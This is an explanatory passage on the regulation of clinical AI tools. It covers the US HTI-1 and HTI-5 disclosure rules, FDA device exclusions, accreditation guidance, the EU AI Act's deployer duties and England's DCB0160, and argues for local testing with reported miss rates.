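US rules for health software have mostly required developers to disclose information, rather than requiring hospitals to test the software. A 2024 federal rule, HTI-1, required developers of certified record systems to provide "source attributes" for predictive tools by the end of that year. The attributes listed in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) include the intended use, uses outside the tool's scope, and descriptions of the training and test data. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the resulting disclosures to a nutrition label.

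HTI-1 also had entries for a tool's performance on outside data and on local data, but a developer could mark them as unavailable. A hospital could therefore receive a complete label with no evidence from any similar hospital.

A newer rule, HTI-5, removes the source attributes. According to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), the rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, published the rule in October 2026. It takes effect on December 28, and some provisions follow on January 1, 2027. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* adds that developers will no longer have to submit plans for testing their products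 in real use.

In its *HTI-5 Final Rule*, ONC justifies the changes as a way to lower developers' costs and support innovation. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

The source attributes helped a hospital decide what to test, though they never established that a model was safe there. If a fall detector's label showed that it was trained only on adult inpatients in one city, a rural hospital with many child patients would know which notes to test first. Hospitals can still ask for this information in their contracts, along with the threshold used in the developer's tests and notice of any new version. A large health system will probably find these terms easier to negotiate than an independent hospital with 20 beds.

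### Which text models fall outside device law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes administrative software and decision support that meets four conditions. The decision support must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must advise health professionals rather than patients, and must let those professionals review the basis for its advice so that they don't rely primarily on the software. FDA guidance interprets these conditions but isn't binding.

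Device law can therefore cover a model or exclude it, depending on how the model is used. A fall detector that only produces a monthly count for managers would usually be excluded. One that prompts nurses to review sedatives may still be excluded if it shows them the sentence it relied on and they can judge the advice for themselves. The exclusion would be harder to claim if the detector showed only a score. Software that suggests billing codes or removes names from notes would usually be excluded too.

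Even when a text model is a medical device, its manufacturer has the main duties. The FDA can ask the manufacturer for evidence from several hospitals, but this doesn't generally require each hospital that buys the model to repeat the test.

Tools outside device law can still cause harm. For example, de-identification software that misses a surname can expose a patient, and no device regulator will have checked how often this happens.

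### Accreditation guidance and European rules

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued guidance on AI in September 2025. It advises hospitals to monitor the quality of AI tools in use and to assess them for risk and bias. This advice comes closer to local validation than US certification rules do, but it was voluntary when issued, so a hospital could ignore it without losing accreditation.

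The EU AI Act places binding duties on "deployers", the organisations that use high-risk AI. As adopted in 2024, the Act counts systems for triaging emergency patients and medical devices that need assessment by an outside body as high-risk. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and assign people to oversee it. If they control the input data, they must also make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The provider must test the system's accuracy and state it in the instructions.

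None of these duties clearly requires a hospital to label its own notes and count missed cases, although a hospital would struggle to monitor a triage model properly without doing so. The EU has postponed the duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as triage, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

England has an older standard, DCB0160, for organisations that deploy health software. The 2018 version requires them to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case. A hospital installing a summary tool would need to consider what could happen if the tool left out a blood thinner. These records provide evidence from the deploying site, but a hospital can complete a hazard log without measuring how often each hazard occurs.

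| Text | Status | Main duty falls on | Evidence from the deploying hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Binding, for devices only | Manufacturer | Not generally required from each buyer |
| HTI-1 source attributes | Binding until HTI-5 takes effect | Software developer | An entry for local results, which could stay empty |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance (2025) | Voluntary | Hospital | Advises monitoring and risk assessment |
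| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider and deployer | Monitoring, with no set measure of error |
| DCB0160 (2018 version) | Binding in England | Deploying organisation | Hazard log and safety case |

*Mapping AI regulation in health care with the Health & AI Policy Index* examined policies in place on January 1, 2026, and found that most were advisory and concerned with transparency, while binding clinical rules were less common. *Governance of artificial intelligence for health systems, WHO European Region* (Adib, Letchford and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten of the 50 countries in the region that answered a survey between June 2024 and March 2025 had developed new AI laws specifically for health.

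### Why a simple testing requirement would not be enough

Among US hospitals with predictive models, 71% report testing most of those models for accuracy, which is more than the law requires. A new rule that only required hospitals to "validate" their models would change little at these hospitals. The leaders in the 2026 survey used that word for work ranging from checking a workflow to tracking clinical safety, so nearly all of them could already claim to comply.

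Longhurst has proposed that Medicare require hospitals that use AI to have a committee overseeing its results. This would at least make someone responsible for knowing whether anyone had tested a model. In 2024, one respondent in seven could not say. But a committee can approve a tool without seeing its miss rate. A stronger rule would require hospitals to report how many true cases were in the local test, how many of them the model missed, and which version they tested.

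Small hospitals would find such a rule hardest to meet because they have few cases to test on. Regulators could let them share the labelling, or make vendors pay for it at the hospitals that buy their models. If vendors paid, the hospitals would still need to choose the notes and control the labels. Otherwise the vendor would again be supplying both the model and the test.
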